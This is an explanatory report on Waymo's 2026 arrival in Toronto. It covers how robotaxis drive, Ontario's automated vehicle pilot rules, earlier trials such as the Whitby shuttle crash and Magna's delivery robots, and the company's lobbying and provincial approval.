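# Waymo in Toronto: the vehicles seen in November 2026 and the safety concerns about them

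## What a robotaxi is and how one is prepared for a new city

In early November 2026 people began to see Waymo cars on Toronto's streets, and MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026) reported the first safety concerns on 3 November. Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are taxis that an automated driving system operates with nobody at the wheel. The Toronto cars, however, had human drivers. Waymo carries no passengers in the city and does not plan to before 2028.

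Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. It started in 2009 as Google's self-driving-car project and became a separate company in 2016. In October 2020 it began opening driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, according to *Waymo launches 'fully driverless' rides* (Sagan, 2020). Much of its growth is recent. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By early September it was serving 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

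The newest figures are second-hand, from the forecasting site FutureSearch: 15 cities by late October, 4,488 vehicles in the recall papers that Waymo filed in November, and about 6 million driverless miles (9.7 million kilometres) a week by 24 November. *Waymo eyes Toronto launch in 2028. Here's what to know* (Casaletto, 2026) gave a weekly distance of four million kilometres, apparently a slip for the four million miles that Waymo was reporting in the spring. A Waymo spokesperson said only, on 17 November, that the company was providing "over half a million" paid trips a week, roughly what it had been announcing since March. FutureSearch estimates the true number at between 550,000 and 700,000.

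Waymo's cars are spread unevenly across its cities, and a new city starts with few of them. In September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cited Bloomberg estimates ranging from more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles to 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

### How the car drives itself

Waymo's automated driving system, the Waymo Driver, consists of sensors, computers and software that Waymo installs in a car. According to the technology site Built In, it can control all aspects of driving without human input. In a hypothetical example of how it works, a robotaxi is driving down a Toronto side street at 40 km/h. A delivery van is stopped at the curb, and a woman hidden behind it is about to step into the road.

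The car carries lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distances, building up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and copes better with rain and fog. Cameras add the colour of brake lights and traffic signals and the lettering on street signs. Waymo says the sensors can see up to 300 metres in all directions, day or night. Steven Waslander, a professor at the University of Toronto's Institute for Aerospace Studies, told CTV News that this constant all-round view is the big advantage over human drivers, along with never getting tired. The advantage is real, but the sensors cannot see through the body of a vehicle. They might detect the woman behind the van if a lidar pulse hit her shoes under it or a camera caught her head through its windows,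 but otherwise they would detect only the van.

The car also has a map far more detailed than the one on a phone. Waymo's staff make it in advance by driving the streets and recording lane edges, curbs, crosswalks, stop lines and signals. The software matches live lidar points against this map to locate the car to within centimetres. Anything the sensors detect that is not on the map is either a moving object or a change in the street. On the side street, the map shows the curb and the parking lane but not the van.

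Next, the software detects objects by grouping the sensor readings, and gives each object a type, size, position and speed. It classifies the van as a stationary vehicle. When the woman's leg and shoulder clear the van's bumper, it classifies her as a pedestrian entering the lane at walking pace. The software then computes several paths each object might take over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. The woman may stop at the edge of the van, keep crossing or start running. Waymo trains the system to anticipate the movements of pedestrians, cyclists and cars in this way. A good system also has to allow for people the sensors have not yet detected, since there is often someone behind a delivery van.

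Last, the software chooses a path by comparing possible manoeuvres (brake, hold speed, move left) for collision risk, legality and comfort. It then sends the best one to the brakes and steering. The whole cycle repeats many times a second.

Whether the car can stop in time depends heavily on its speed before the woman appears. A car travelling at speed *v* that starts braking after a delay *t*, and then slows at a steady rate *a*, covers a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared (round values for illustration, not Waymo's), the car needs about 12 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 18 metres from 50 km/h. If the woman steps out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops before reaching her and the faster one hits her, even though both have the same sensors and software. A human driver who takes a full second to brake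 needs 20 metres even from 40 km/h. If she steps out five metres ahead, neither the software nor the human can stop in time.

It is harder to establish how sharply Waymo separates these steps in its code. *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a set of personal notes and a weak source, says the company prefers a few large components to one network that turns camera images directly into driving. Waymo published a research model of the single-network kind, EMMA, in October 2024, but according to the notes it was not in the company's working cars as of early 2026.

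Remote assistance is for slower problems, since no one in an office could brake for the woman in time. Suppose the van has stopped across the only lane while its driver unloads. The robotaxi halts behind it and the software sends a query to Waymo's staff, who might confirm that the lane is blocked and that the car may pass on the other side. The onboard system still steers and brakes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, to report that Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. There were about four stops for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 330 kilometres, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

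### Level 4 and the conditions attached to it

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 system drives under set conditions, but a person has to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system also drives under set conditions, but it needs no human help and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails. A Level 5 system would drive itself under all conditions, but no company offers one. Waymo's system is Level 4. The grade depends on what engineers designed the system to do, so it stays the same when a Waymo employee sits at the wheel during a test.

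A Level 4 rating applies only within a system's operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker has approved it. The maker can widen or narrow this domain at will. In late October 2026, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles of territory in five American cities, an area about the size of the City of Toronto. Three weeks later, it suspended driverless rides on all freeways after California barred them from its own, according to CityNews' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The cars remained Level 4 through both changes. Whether a Waymo can drive safely in Toronto therefore depends on the streets, speeds and weather.

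### From manual driving to paid rides

Waymo enters a new city in four stages: manual driving, supervised testing, driverless testing and paid driverless service. Each stage produces a different kind of evidence about safety.

In manual driving, a person drives the car while its sensors record the streets. The recordings provide the map and examples of local situations. Waymo's drivers covered tens of thousands of miles in London, and the company used the data as a baseline and to train the system in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). Work in Chicago also began with what one Illinois legislator, in a statement that Waymo published, called "initial mapping and manual testing".

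Manual driving provides almost no evidence about the automated system's safety, because a human driver is responsible for both the collisions and the safe trips. Simulation provides better evidence, because engineers can rerun the side street scene with the woman stepping out half a second earlier, at night, or with a cyclist coming up on the left. But simulated pedestrians move only as their makers' data and assumptions dictate, and recordings from a manually driven car capture how people on the street react to a human driver.

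In supervised testing, the software drives while a safety driver (Waymo's term is "autonomous specialist") stays ready to take over. This stage began in London in April 2026. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes a routine for every new city: Waymo compares the system's driving with a proven baseline, identifies what is unique to the city, refines the software where necessary, and checks the result on the road and in simulation. Each takeover by a safety driver marks a moment when the software may have been about to make a mistake.

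The safety driver also makes test results harder to interpret. If the safety driver brakes for the woman behind the van, engineers can only estimate, by replaying the scene, whether the software would have braked a tenth of a second later or not at all. Nervous safety drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, so takeover counts from different cities or companies are hard to compare. Safety drivers can also fail to watch the road. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and American investigators concluded that the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone. The death has shaped policy discussions around the world ever since, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo eyes Canada as next market for robotaxi expansion*.

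In driverless testing, no one sits in the driver's seat, and the first riders are usually Waymo's own staff. Waymo (2026) announced this step for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in July. New vehicle models also go through this step. Employees took driverless trips in the Ojai, Waymo's newer van-like model, for months before the company offered free rides to selected members of the public, according to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle*. The company holds a formal safety review before it deploys the system on public roads. It has published the criteria, but it decides itself whether they are met. Ontario sets its own conditions for testing without a driver.

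This is the only stage at which anyone can observe the system with no human in the car to correct it. But a test fleet drives relatively few miles, and serious crashes are rare whoever is driving. Waymo estimates that a typical human driver in Atlanta would be involved in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles. Waymo's cars drove that distance there and had none. Yet a system only as safe as the typical driver would also have a 30 percent chance of no such crashes over the same distance (e to the power of −1.2, if crashes occur independently and at a constant rate). That chance falls to 5 percent at about 13.5 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, Bloomberg's estimate for Dallas, would need almost two years to drive that far at the average mileage per car of Waymo's fleet in November.

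A few months of driverless testing in Toronto could reveal blunders and a high rate of minor collisions, which are common enough to count, but not whether the cars seriously injure fewer people than Toronto's drivers do. On serious injuries, the case for opening the service will have to rest largely on Waymo's record elsewhere and how well it applies to Toronto.

Paid driverless service usually opens in stages. Waymo admitted its first public riders in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, and on 14 October it announced that anyone in those cities with the app could now hail a car (Waymo, 2026). The expansion from invited riders to everyone took longer in Dallas and Houston, from February to August.

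A paid service accumulates mileage that a test fleet lacks. It also reveals behaviour that testing would miss, such as how the cars handle drop-offs on streets with nowhere to pull over, or what they do between fares. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. But the best evidence arrives after the public has taken on the risk. It can also become outdated, because new software or a wider operational design domain changes the system being evaluated.

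Toronto is at the start of this sequence, according to Waymo. On 16 October 2026, Waymo (2026) wrote that its cars would begin driving manually in the city within days, first for mapping and then for testing with specialists at the wheel. Casaletto reported that Ontario has approved both manual driving and testing. Accounts differ on when the software will start driving. CP24's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026) placed mapping and test runs together in a phase beginning that fall, while McGrath's *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?* (2026) had test drives starting in 2027. Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026) dated the "test phase" to October without specifying who or what was driving. A passer-by would struggle to tell whether a person or the software is driving, since someone sits behind the wheel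 either way. Waymo has yet to begin driverless testing in Toronto, and the 2028 target leaves it at least a year to complete that stage. In San Diego, Waymo opened its service to everyone a little over three months after announcing driverless testing in July.

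## Ontario's testing rules and the first trials around Toronto, 2016 to 2025

Ontario already had rules for manual driving, supervised testing and driverless testing when Waymo's cars arrived. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 306/15* (2015), made under the Highway Traffic Act, created the province's pilot program for testing automated vehicles, which opened on 1 January 2016. No other Canadian province regulated such tests at the time, according to the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles (AVs) in Ontario* (2025), slides for a national meeting of road officials. By June 2025, fifteen organisations had taken part and three were still active. Waymo joined in October 2026.

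### Who may test, and on what terms

Section 4 of the regulation bans driving automated vehicles on Ontario roads except as the regulation permits. The ban covers vehicles with systems at Level 3 or higher, but since 2019 it has excluded cars that come from the factory at Level 3, which ordinary drivers may use. Section 5 makes one exception, which allows a vehicle on the road only for testing and only if its owner has approval from the Registrar of Motor Vehicles, a provincial official. A permanent taxi business does not fit that wording. It is less clear when a test becomes a business, because section 5 does not mention fares, and earlier participants delivered groceries for a supermarket chain and carried transit passengers during their trials.

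Under section 2, the rules apply whether or not the automated driving system is on. They therefore cover the Waymo cars that people noticed in November 2026 even when an employee steers by hand, and Waymo needs the same approval and insurance, and has the same duty to report collisions, as it would if the software were driving. Section 1 also makes the person in the driver's seat the legal driver in both cases. If the software ran a red light during supervised testing, the police would treat the safety driver as the driver, even if that person had not touched the pedals.

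Section 7 limits who may apply. If a vehicle was automated from the start, its owner must be its manufacturer and be authorized under federal law to sell vehicles in Canada. If an ordinary vehicle was converted, its owner must have done the conversion. That owner must also be a technology company, a research institution, or a maker of automated vehicles or their parts, and must satisfy the Registrar that it has the expertise. Waymo, which installs its system in cars, appears to fit the rule for conversions. A taxi firm that bought finished robotaxis from Waymo could not get approval to test them itself. The section restricts testing to companies that understand their systems, but it does not assess how well those systems drive.

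That check is up to the Registrar. Under section 8, the Registrar may ask an applicant for any relevant information and a demonstration that the vehicle can drive safely in Ontario. Section 9 allows the Registrar to attach any conditions to an approval, or to refuse it if the testing does not look safe and lawful. Section 10 allows the Registrar to revoke an approval if the owner gave false information, broke a condition or tested unsafely, and the revocation takes effect on the day the owner receives the notice. The regulation sets no fixed standard for approval, such as a minimum distance on a test track, a maximum rate of takeovers or a driving exam. How strict Ontario is with a company therefore depends mostly on what the Registrar asks for and on the conditions in the company's approval.

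Section 13 requires a person at the wheel to stay in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle at all times and carry a copy of the approval. After a collision or a traffic stop, the driver must tell the police officer that the vehicle is automated and part of a test. Under section 12, the car must have a control within easy reach that turns the system on and off, and an alarm in case the system fails. These rules rely on the driver's attention, which lapsed in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018.

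Section 2.2 requires at least $5 million in liability insurance, or $8 million for a vehicle that seats eight or more passengers. Ordinary Ontario drivers need only $200,000. Section 15 gives the owner 10 days to report "any collision", even a minor one, to the Registrar. The report must include who and what was involved, where the collision happened, its apparent cause, and the injuries and damage.

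### Testing with nobody in the driver's seat

Every test in Ontario needed a driver until 1 January 2019, when the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 517/18* (2018) came into force. It added section 13.1, under which the driver's duties do not apply to a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle operating without a driver. The amendment also allowed tests of truck convoys. Automated trucks have had a separate pilot since August 2025 under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 161/25* (2025).

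The regulation contains few safeguards for a car with an empty driver's seat. Most are on the ministry's program page, *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, and in the program's application form. The Registrar can impose conditions under section 9, so the province could probably tighten or loosen most of these safeguards without amending the regulation.

The applicant must declare, based on earlier testing, that its technology is safe and effective. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation may ask for proof. According to its application form, staff can request "testing video or in-person demonstration". A demonstration could expose a car that cannot handle a four-way stop, but to judge the risk of serious injuries, the province would be relying on the company's declaration and its record elsewhere.

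The applicant must also be able to monitor the vehicle, control it if required and bring it to a safe stop. It is unclear how Waymo would meet this condition, because its remote assistance staff advise the car but do not drive it. The program page's phrase "monitor and control" could mean that someone must be able to drive the car remotely. The application form is more lenient and accepts any direct oversight that can stop the vehicle safely, such as a remote link or a trained passenger with a stop switch. The ministry will have to decide which reading applies before Waymo removes its drivers from the cars in Toronto.

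A company testing a driverless vehicle must write a plan for police, firefighters, paramedics and municipalities that explains how the vehicle will behave around emergency crews and construction zones. It must tell the affected municipalities where it will test, and get the ministry's approval before testing on provincial highways. It must also describe the vehicle's operational design domain to the ministry. The vehicle must carry signs that identify it as a driverless vehicle under test.

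None of these conditions applies while a person sits in the driver's seat. The program therefore did not require Waymo to put signs on the cars it was driving manually in Toronto in November 2026, or to send the city a plan for emergency crews beforehand. A company can do both voluntarily.

The ministry also lists "accept full liability" as a condition for driverless testing, but not for all participants. A cyclist hit by a Waymo car with an employee at the wheel would make an ordinary claim against the driver and the owner. The cyclist would be in a reasonable position, because a court could examine the driver's conduct and there would be at least $5 million in insurance behind the claim.

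A driverless car has no driver to sue, so section 2.1, which also dates from 2019, lets an injured person recover losses from the vehicle's owner, less a share for the injured person's own fault. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian whose losses come to $1 million, and a court assigns 30 percent of the fault to the pedestrian for stepping out from behind a van. The owner would then owe $700,000. The ministry does not define "full liability" on its program page. Given section 2.1, it probably means that the company has no driver to share the blame with, rather than that it pays for every loss regardless of who caused it.

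Responsibility for traffic offences is less settled. The Highway Traffic Act applies to the owner of a driverless vehicle "with necessary modifications", which leaves police officers to work out who gets the ticket. Ashley Curtis, then acting head of Toronto's Transportation Services, asked the province in *Comments from the City of Toronto (COT) on the Proposed Extension* (2024) to clarify who should be charged when a driverless or remotely operated vehicle is at fault. The letter is dated 22 October 2024, but the year is apparently an error for 2025, since the letter discusses a trial that began in May 2025 and the City Clerk lists it under 2025.

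### What the public can find out

According to the Government of Ontario, participants in these tests meet ministry staff twice a year and fill out an annual form that covers speeds, road types, collisions and disengagements, the moments when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Section 17 of the regulation allows the Minister of Transportation to demand further reports and records. Owners must keep their records for three years after the regulation ends, or until October 2030 if it expires as planned in October 2027. All of this information goes to the Registrar or the ministry, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish it.

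Toronto's city staff have had trouble finding out about automated vehicle testing on the city's roads. The City of Toronto's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto Under the Highway Traffic Act* (2025), which staff prepared for councillors in April 2025, notes that the ministry does not share the annual reports with municipalities. Staff compiled a list of earlier trials from participants' websites and news stories, and called it partial. It includes a shuttle on a 2.7-kilometre loop at the University of Waterloo, and a grocery truck in Peel Region, west of Toronto, that made more than 150,000 deliveries for the supermarket company Loblaw, always with a safety driver. The province has told people who wanted to see its permits to file freedom-of-information requests, according to The Trillium's *Councillors raise concerns about province's self-driving vehicle pilot* (2025).

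American regulators publish more. California has long given companies the same 10 days to report a collision during testing, but its Department of Motor Vehicles posts the reports on its website. The California Public Utilities Commission publishes data on paid driverless services, which Hubbard used to count Waymo's remote assistance stops and empty miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it releases the reports as downloadable data files. The American record is incomplete because companies can ask the regulator to withhold parts of a report as confidential, including the written account of the crash.

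An outsider can compare Waymo's reported crashes in an American city with the miles driven there and dispute the company's conclusions. Nobody outside government could do this for Toronto unless Waymo or the province released the figures. Public access to these figures will matter most in the driverless stage, when the car no longer has a person inside who might talk about what happened.

Curtis asked the province to close much of this gap. The letter proposed a public list of every approved trial with its location, number of vehicles, operating conditions, total hours or kilometres, and traffic incidents. It also proposed that companies report their own safety figures, such as takeovers per 1,000 kilometres and near misses, and share anonymised data with municipalities. Finally, it asked for a strict limit on the size of each company's fleet until its vehicles could obey all the basic rules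 of the road. These proposals would not require companies to reveal how their software works.

A month later, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 268/25* (2025) amended the regulation, changing only its expiry date. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation had considered wider changes, set out in its *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021), but dropped them in August 2025 after almost four years. So the regulation that now governs Waymo's cars is essentially the one from 2019, written before Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public, even in Phoenix. The Registrar could still write some of the city's requests into individual approvals.

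The regulation also required the minister to complete an evaluation of automated vehicles on Ontario's roads before 1 January 2026, though again with no duty to publish it. In June 2025 the ministry had still not decided how safe the vehicles should have to be. Jerome Brideau, a team leader in its road safety office, ended the slides for the national meeting by asking officials whether the evidence should show that automated vehicles are as safe as human drivers, significantly safer or nearly perfect. The province can approve tests without answering that question, but it is much harder to see how it could judge a permanent service without doing so.

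### The Whitby shuttle crash

In December 2021 a shuttle in the pilot program crashed in Whitby, a town in Durham Region, east of Toronto. The shuttle ran on a six-kilometre loop from the local commuter rail station, with an attendant aboard who could stop it or take control. According to Durham Region Transit (2022), more than 250 passengers had a chance to ride during the four-month project, and the shuttle covered 2,390 kilometres, partly in automated mode and partly in manual. The project was much smaller than Waymo's current operation, whose fleet drives that distance in about two and a half minutes.

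At about 3:50 p.m. on 16 December the shuttle was heading south on Watson Street West when it went out of control, veered across the opposite lane and hit a tree. The attendant, a 23-year-old man, was alone on board and suffered life-threatening injuries. He later left hospital, and police expected him to recover fully.

Within three weeks, Durham police ruled out the software as the reason the shuttle left the road. Suspicion had fallen on it because news reports described the vehicle as an autonomous bus. According to the police statement, reprinted in full in Today's Northumberland's *Durham Police* (2022), the shuttle was in manual mode before and when it left the road. The safety systems that worked in automated mode were therefore off. Durham Region Transit confirmed both points in February and added that the shuttle had not been in service at the time.

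Because the automated driving system was not engaged, the crash is not evidence that it drove badly. The shuttle could have gone out of control because of a mistake by the attendant or a fault in the steering or brakes. The police finding does not rule out either, and the investigation was still open when police released it.

In the Whitby crash, switching the shuttle to manual mode turned off the systems meant to prevent a collision, so manual driving is not necessarily the harmless stage of a trial that people tend to consider it. That was one shuttle from one manufacturer, and Waymo's cars are different machines. But the city could reasonably ask Waymo which collision-avoidance functions, if any, keep working while an employee drives by hand.

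The consequences also affected a trial in Toronto of a shuttle from the same manufacturer, Local Motors. The city, the Toronto Transit Commission and Metrolinx, the provincial transit agency, wanted the shuttle to connect the West Rouge neighbourhood with Rouge Hill station, four kilometres away. One aim was to learn how such shuttles operate in mixed traffic and bad weather, according to the City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study* (2022). Staff tested the shuttle for two months in the fall of 2021, including in rain and snow, but never opened it to the public.

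Both shuttles stopped running in December 2021 because of the police investigation, according to Metrolinx (2022). On 28 January the City of Toronto (2022) announced the end of its road trial. Local Motors had gone out of business, and the ministry had suspended its approval because of the Whitby crash. This is a rare public example of the province using its power over approvals. The province used it broadly, halting a trial in Toronto over a crash in Whitby in which a person was driving. The suspension was still in place about three weeks after police reported that the automated system had been off.

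### Magna's delivery vehicles

Toronto's second trial was the first with nobody aboard. Magna International, an auto-parts company based in Aurora, north of the city, began it on 26 May 2025. The vehicle was a three-wheeled electric delivery robot, 1.8 metres long, 1.1 metres wide and nearly as tall as a sedan. It had lockers for food and other small packages but no room for a person. Customers walked to the curb and opened a locker with a code. Magna says the robot weighs about 225 kilograms and describes its driving system as Level 4.

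The trial ran under the regulation's driverless provisions, with many additional limits. The robot could go no faster than 32 km/h, could use only streets with a speed limit of 40 km/h or less, and made no left turns. A car followed it everywhere, carrying a driver and a second person who watched the robot and could press an emergency stop. A remote operator elsewhere in Toronto could take full control of the driving. Magna planned to pause the robots in heavy rain, in moderate or heavy snow, and whenever snow hid the road markings. It hoped eventually to run 20 of them across a large part of the west end, but the ministry approved two.

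City staff gave no opinion on how well the automated system could drive. They noticed that Magna had answered many of their safety questions by citing the people in the following car and at the remote station. Relying on those people is sensible for a first trial, but it limits what the trial can show about vehicles that operate without such an escort.

Magna's delivery robot is also smaller and slower than a robotaxi, so a clean record would be good news for people who walk and cycle near delivery robots but weak evidence about robotaxis on Toronto's main streets. The energy a vehicle brings to a collision is *mv*²/2, where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Magna's robot has about 9 kilojoules at 32 km/h. A two-tonne car (a round weight, not Waymo's) has about 193 kilojoules at 50 km/h, more than 20 times as much.

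The regulation gives municipalities no power to approve a trial or opt out of one. "Basically, we can't say no," councillor Mike Colle told a committee meeting in May 2025, according to The Trillium. The ministry did let city staff review and comment on Magna's application, which the regulation does not require. Staff asked the ministry to write Magna's limits into the approval and to keep the robots off particularly busy routes.

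Whether the ministry agreed is not public. According to the City of Toronto's *Supplementary Report on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto* (2025), councillors asked for the approval letter, the ministry's reply to the city's comments, and related correspondence. The province requested that all of it stay confidential, though councillors could read the documents in private.

Privacy was another complaint. Magna blurred licence plates in its recordings but left faces visible, saying that a pedestrian's gaze helps the software predict whether they are about to cross. In June 2025, council directed staff to tell the premier and the transportation minister that it objected to the trial. Neither office replied, according to the City of Toronto's *Correspondence Update on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025).

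blogTO's *Waymo self-driving taxis could be coming to Toronto* (2025) reported that city officials had observed "frequent abrupt stops" during Magna's trial. The phrase comes from Curtis's letter, which lists faults from the 2021 shuttle and the Magna robots together and attributes them to "one or both vehicle types", so the abrupt stops may have involved only the shuttle. The letter also lists vehicles that could not turn right on a red light, did not take turns properly at stop signs, veered out of their lane, had turn signals that failed, and shut down in live traffic.

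In Global News' *Magna's automated vehicles faced construction and red light issues*, Jennifer Niece, a policy manager in the city's transportation division, identified the vehicles involved in most of the listed problems. The veering, broken turn signals and shutdown all involved the 2021 shuttle. Members of the public had reported that a Magna robot did not turn right on a red light, and that robots hesitated too long at a few stop signs and near construction signs. City staff had seen the robots in storage but never operating, because nobody had invited them to observe.

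The source of the abrupt stops is therefore uncertain. City officials cannot have seen them in Magna's trial. The stops could have come from the shuttle, which the city tested itself, or from a resident's report about a robot. Either way, they are poor evidence about Waymo, whose manufacturer and vehicle design differ from those of both the shuttle and the robot. The faults attributable to Magna are mild. Drivers in Ontario may turn right on a red light but do not have to, so a robot that waits annoys the people behind it but does not endanger anyone.

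A provincial official told Global News that the ministry had received no reports of collisions, traffic incidents or safety violations during the trial, and Toronto police had received no calls about self-driving vehicles. This is only mildly reassuring, because the approval covered just two robots, each with its own escort, for about five months. A human driver would probably have had no collisions at that scale either, though outsiders can't calculate the expected number for the same route without a published distance.

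Magna ended the trial in the fall of 2025, in October according to blogTO. It had planned to continue until at least December, and longer if the province extended the pilot program. The province proposed an extension in October, so the approaching expiry date is not an obvious explanation for ending the trial. Council's hostility, the cost of sending two people in a car after every delivery, or a change of plan at Magna could each explain it, but there is no evidence to show which did. The City Clerk's report of 19 November records that the trial was over but gives no reason. Magna did not respond when Global News asked about the robots' problems in December.

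## From lobbying to approval, November 2025 to October 2026

Waymo registered to lobby Toronto's city government on 6 November 2025, a few weeks after Magna's trial ended. According to blogTO, the journalist Matt Elliott first reported the filing in the newsletter City Hall Watcher. Waymo's lobbyists wanted to discuss "the potential development of by-laws and regulations related to autonomous driving technologies", and their listed subjects included permission to operate, commercial service, ride-hailing and goods delivery.

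The city was an odd place to start, since it can neither approve nor block a test and, according to its *Testing Automated Vehicles in Toronto*, has no by-laws that deal specifically with automated vehicles. But Toronto does license ride-hailing companies, and McGrath argues that it could, in theory, use that power to impose a charge on driverless cars. Such a by-law would matter mainly once Waymo was selling rides, so the filing looks like early preparation for the paid service. Waymo did not mention goods delivery when it later announced its Toronto plans.

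*Alphabet-owned Waymo registers six lobbyists to promote self-driving cars* (Penrose, 2025) described a nationwide lobbying push on 12 November. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and two other employees registered with Toronto, according to SeekYourSounds' *Waymo looks to bring self driving taxis to Canada*. These three may be among the six lobbyists Penrose reported. Waymo has also registered to lobby federal officials, according to *A future of driverless rides draws closer* (Forster, 2026).

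In mid-December, Tech Newsday and others published a statement from Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher. He wrote that the company was meeting officials across Canada to explain its technology and "advocate for legal frameworks that would allow us to bring" its driverless service to the country. So Waymo was asking for new laws as well as permission to test, and it needed both in Ontario because the pilot program there allows tests but does not provide for a permanent taxi business.

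Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, had earlier planned a Toronto waterfront district called Quayside, where even the public benches would have had sensors collecting data. The project collapsed during the pandemic, and blogTO blames municipal planning hurdles and a changed housing market, among other things. In December 2025, Lorinc predicted in *Waymo aims to get a driverless foot in Toronto's door* that Torontonians, then complaining about a slow new light rail line, might soon be complaining about Waymo's white cars.

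### The plan to apply, spring 2026

Waymo's representatives and hired lobbyists from StrategyCorp began speaking with city officials in December, according to blogTO's *Doubts loom over Waymo taking over Toronto streets with robo taxis* (2026). They met managers in the transportation division and members of Mayor Olivia Chow's staff. During the lobbying, Waymo told Chow's office that it planned to apply to the Ontario pilot program. The Toronto Star reported the plan in April 2026, and the mayor's office described it to CTV News, according to CP24's *Could self-driving rideshare vehicles be coming to Toronto?* (2026), published on 13 April. Two days later, CBC News' *Waymo is taking steps to get its robotaxis on Toronto streets* (2026) reported more cautiously that Waymo "appears to be taking steps" towards Toronto and might face technological and political obstacles as well as the Canadian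 winter.

Chow's objection was about Waymo's effect on workers rather than the risk of crashes. A spokesperson told CTV News that the mayor "will not support Waymo if it costs jobs", pushes down other workers' wages or adds to precarious work, and that Waymo had to show it would do none of these things. Premier Doug Ford had also expressed concern about local jobs, according to blogTO. Neither the provincial transportation minister nor Waymo responded to CTV News.

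The mayor's condition would be hard for any robotaxi company to meet, but it is not binding under the provincial program. Ontario's Registrar of Motor Vehicles can refuse a test that looks unsafe or unlawful, but the regulation does not make employment a ground for refusal. City council had already learned from Magna's trial that its objections had little effect.

It is unclear when Waymo applied. If it was still planning to apply in mid-April, Ontario decided within six months. On 9 October, a week before the announcement, Forster still described Waymo as having spent months talking to officials. Either Ontario gave its approval in the few days before the announcement, or the people who knew about it had kept it quiet.

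### What Ontario approved

Waymo announced its plans in a post on Friday, 16 October 2026, but did not mention the province's approval. The public learned of the approval through reporters. In a Canadian Press story published by CP24 that morning, Waymo said the Ontario government had approved its participation in the pilot program. Casaletto said the approval covered manual driving and testing.

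The approval probably covers only tests with a specialist at the wheel, although the word "testing" could include driverless tests. Casaletto and Waymo both describe tests with specialists at the wheel, and Ontario requires a company to meet further conditions before it tests vehicles with no one in the driver's seat. Nothing in the October coverage suggests that Waymo had met those conditions. The approval also does not allow Waymo to open a taxi service.

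California makes these distinctions clearer with separate permits. Forster explains that a company there needs one permit to test driverless vehicles, another to carry passengers during the tests, and a third to charge fares. Ontario has a testing program with stricter terms for driverless cars, but no equivalent of California's third permit. Even if Waymo completed every test in Toronto without a mishap, it would have no way to apply for a permit to charge fares.

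The conditions attached to an approval can matter more than its general scope, as they did for Magna's robots. It is unclear whether Waymo's approval limits how many cars the company can run, which streets they can use or what weather they can drive in.

Gatik, a Californian company, ran full-sized automated vehicles in the city under the program before Waymo did. It began rolling out 50 automated trucks in 2025 to carry groceries for Loblaw, according to The Canadian Press. Waymo, by contrast, is preparing to carry the public.

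### When supervised testing starts

Reports conflict on whether supervised testing would start in autumn 2026 or in 2027, and Waymo gave no start date in its announcement.

The Canadian Press, citing Waymo, wrote that the first phase included mapping and test runs with a driver, "starting this fall". The English wording could mean that the phase would start in the fall but the test runs would come later. But in the French version, *Waymo souhaite déployer des taxis sans chauffeur à Toronto en 2028*, Reynolds (2026) wrote that both steps would begin in the fall.

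The later date, 2027, comes from two writers who linked to Waymo's Toronto page. McGrath gave it for the test drives, while Herger (2026), in *Waymo Comes to Toronto*, gave it for the launch of the robotaxi service, which conflicts with Waymo's target of 2028 for its first riders. Since both cited the same page, Waymo may have given 2027 there as the date of some step, but the writers applied it to different steps.

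The Canadian Press account is the stronger evidence because it attributes the timing to Waymo and the French text is hard to misread. Waymo therefore planned to begin supervised testing in the autumn of 2026. These accounts don't show whether it kept to that plan, and none describes the software driving a car in Toronto.

### What Waymo left out

Waymo did not announce a fleet size, service area or opening date, as EconoTimes' *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (2026) pointed out. Each omission makes the plan's safety harder to judge.

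Fleet size determines how quickly evidence accumulates and how often pedestrians and cyclists will encounter the cars. American fleets vary so widely in size that they are a poor guide to Toronto's. McGrath, a columnist, guesses that there will be at least "scores of new vehicles", mostly downtown.

The service area matters just as much, because a service confined to wide suburban roads would face different hazards from one that shared King Street with streetcars and cyclists. Waymo has said only that its cars will map "local street networks".

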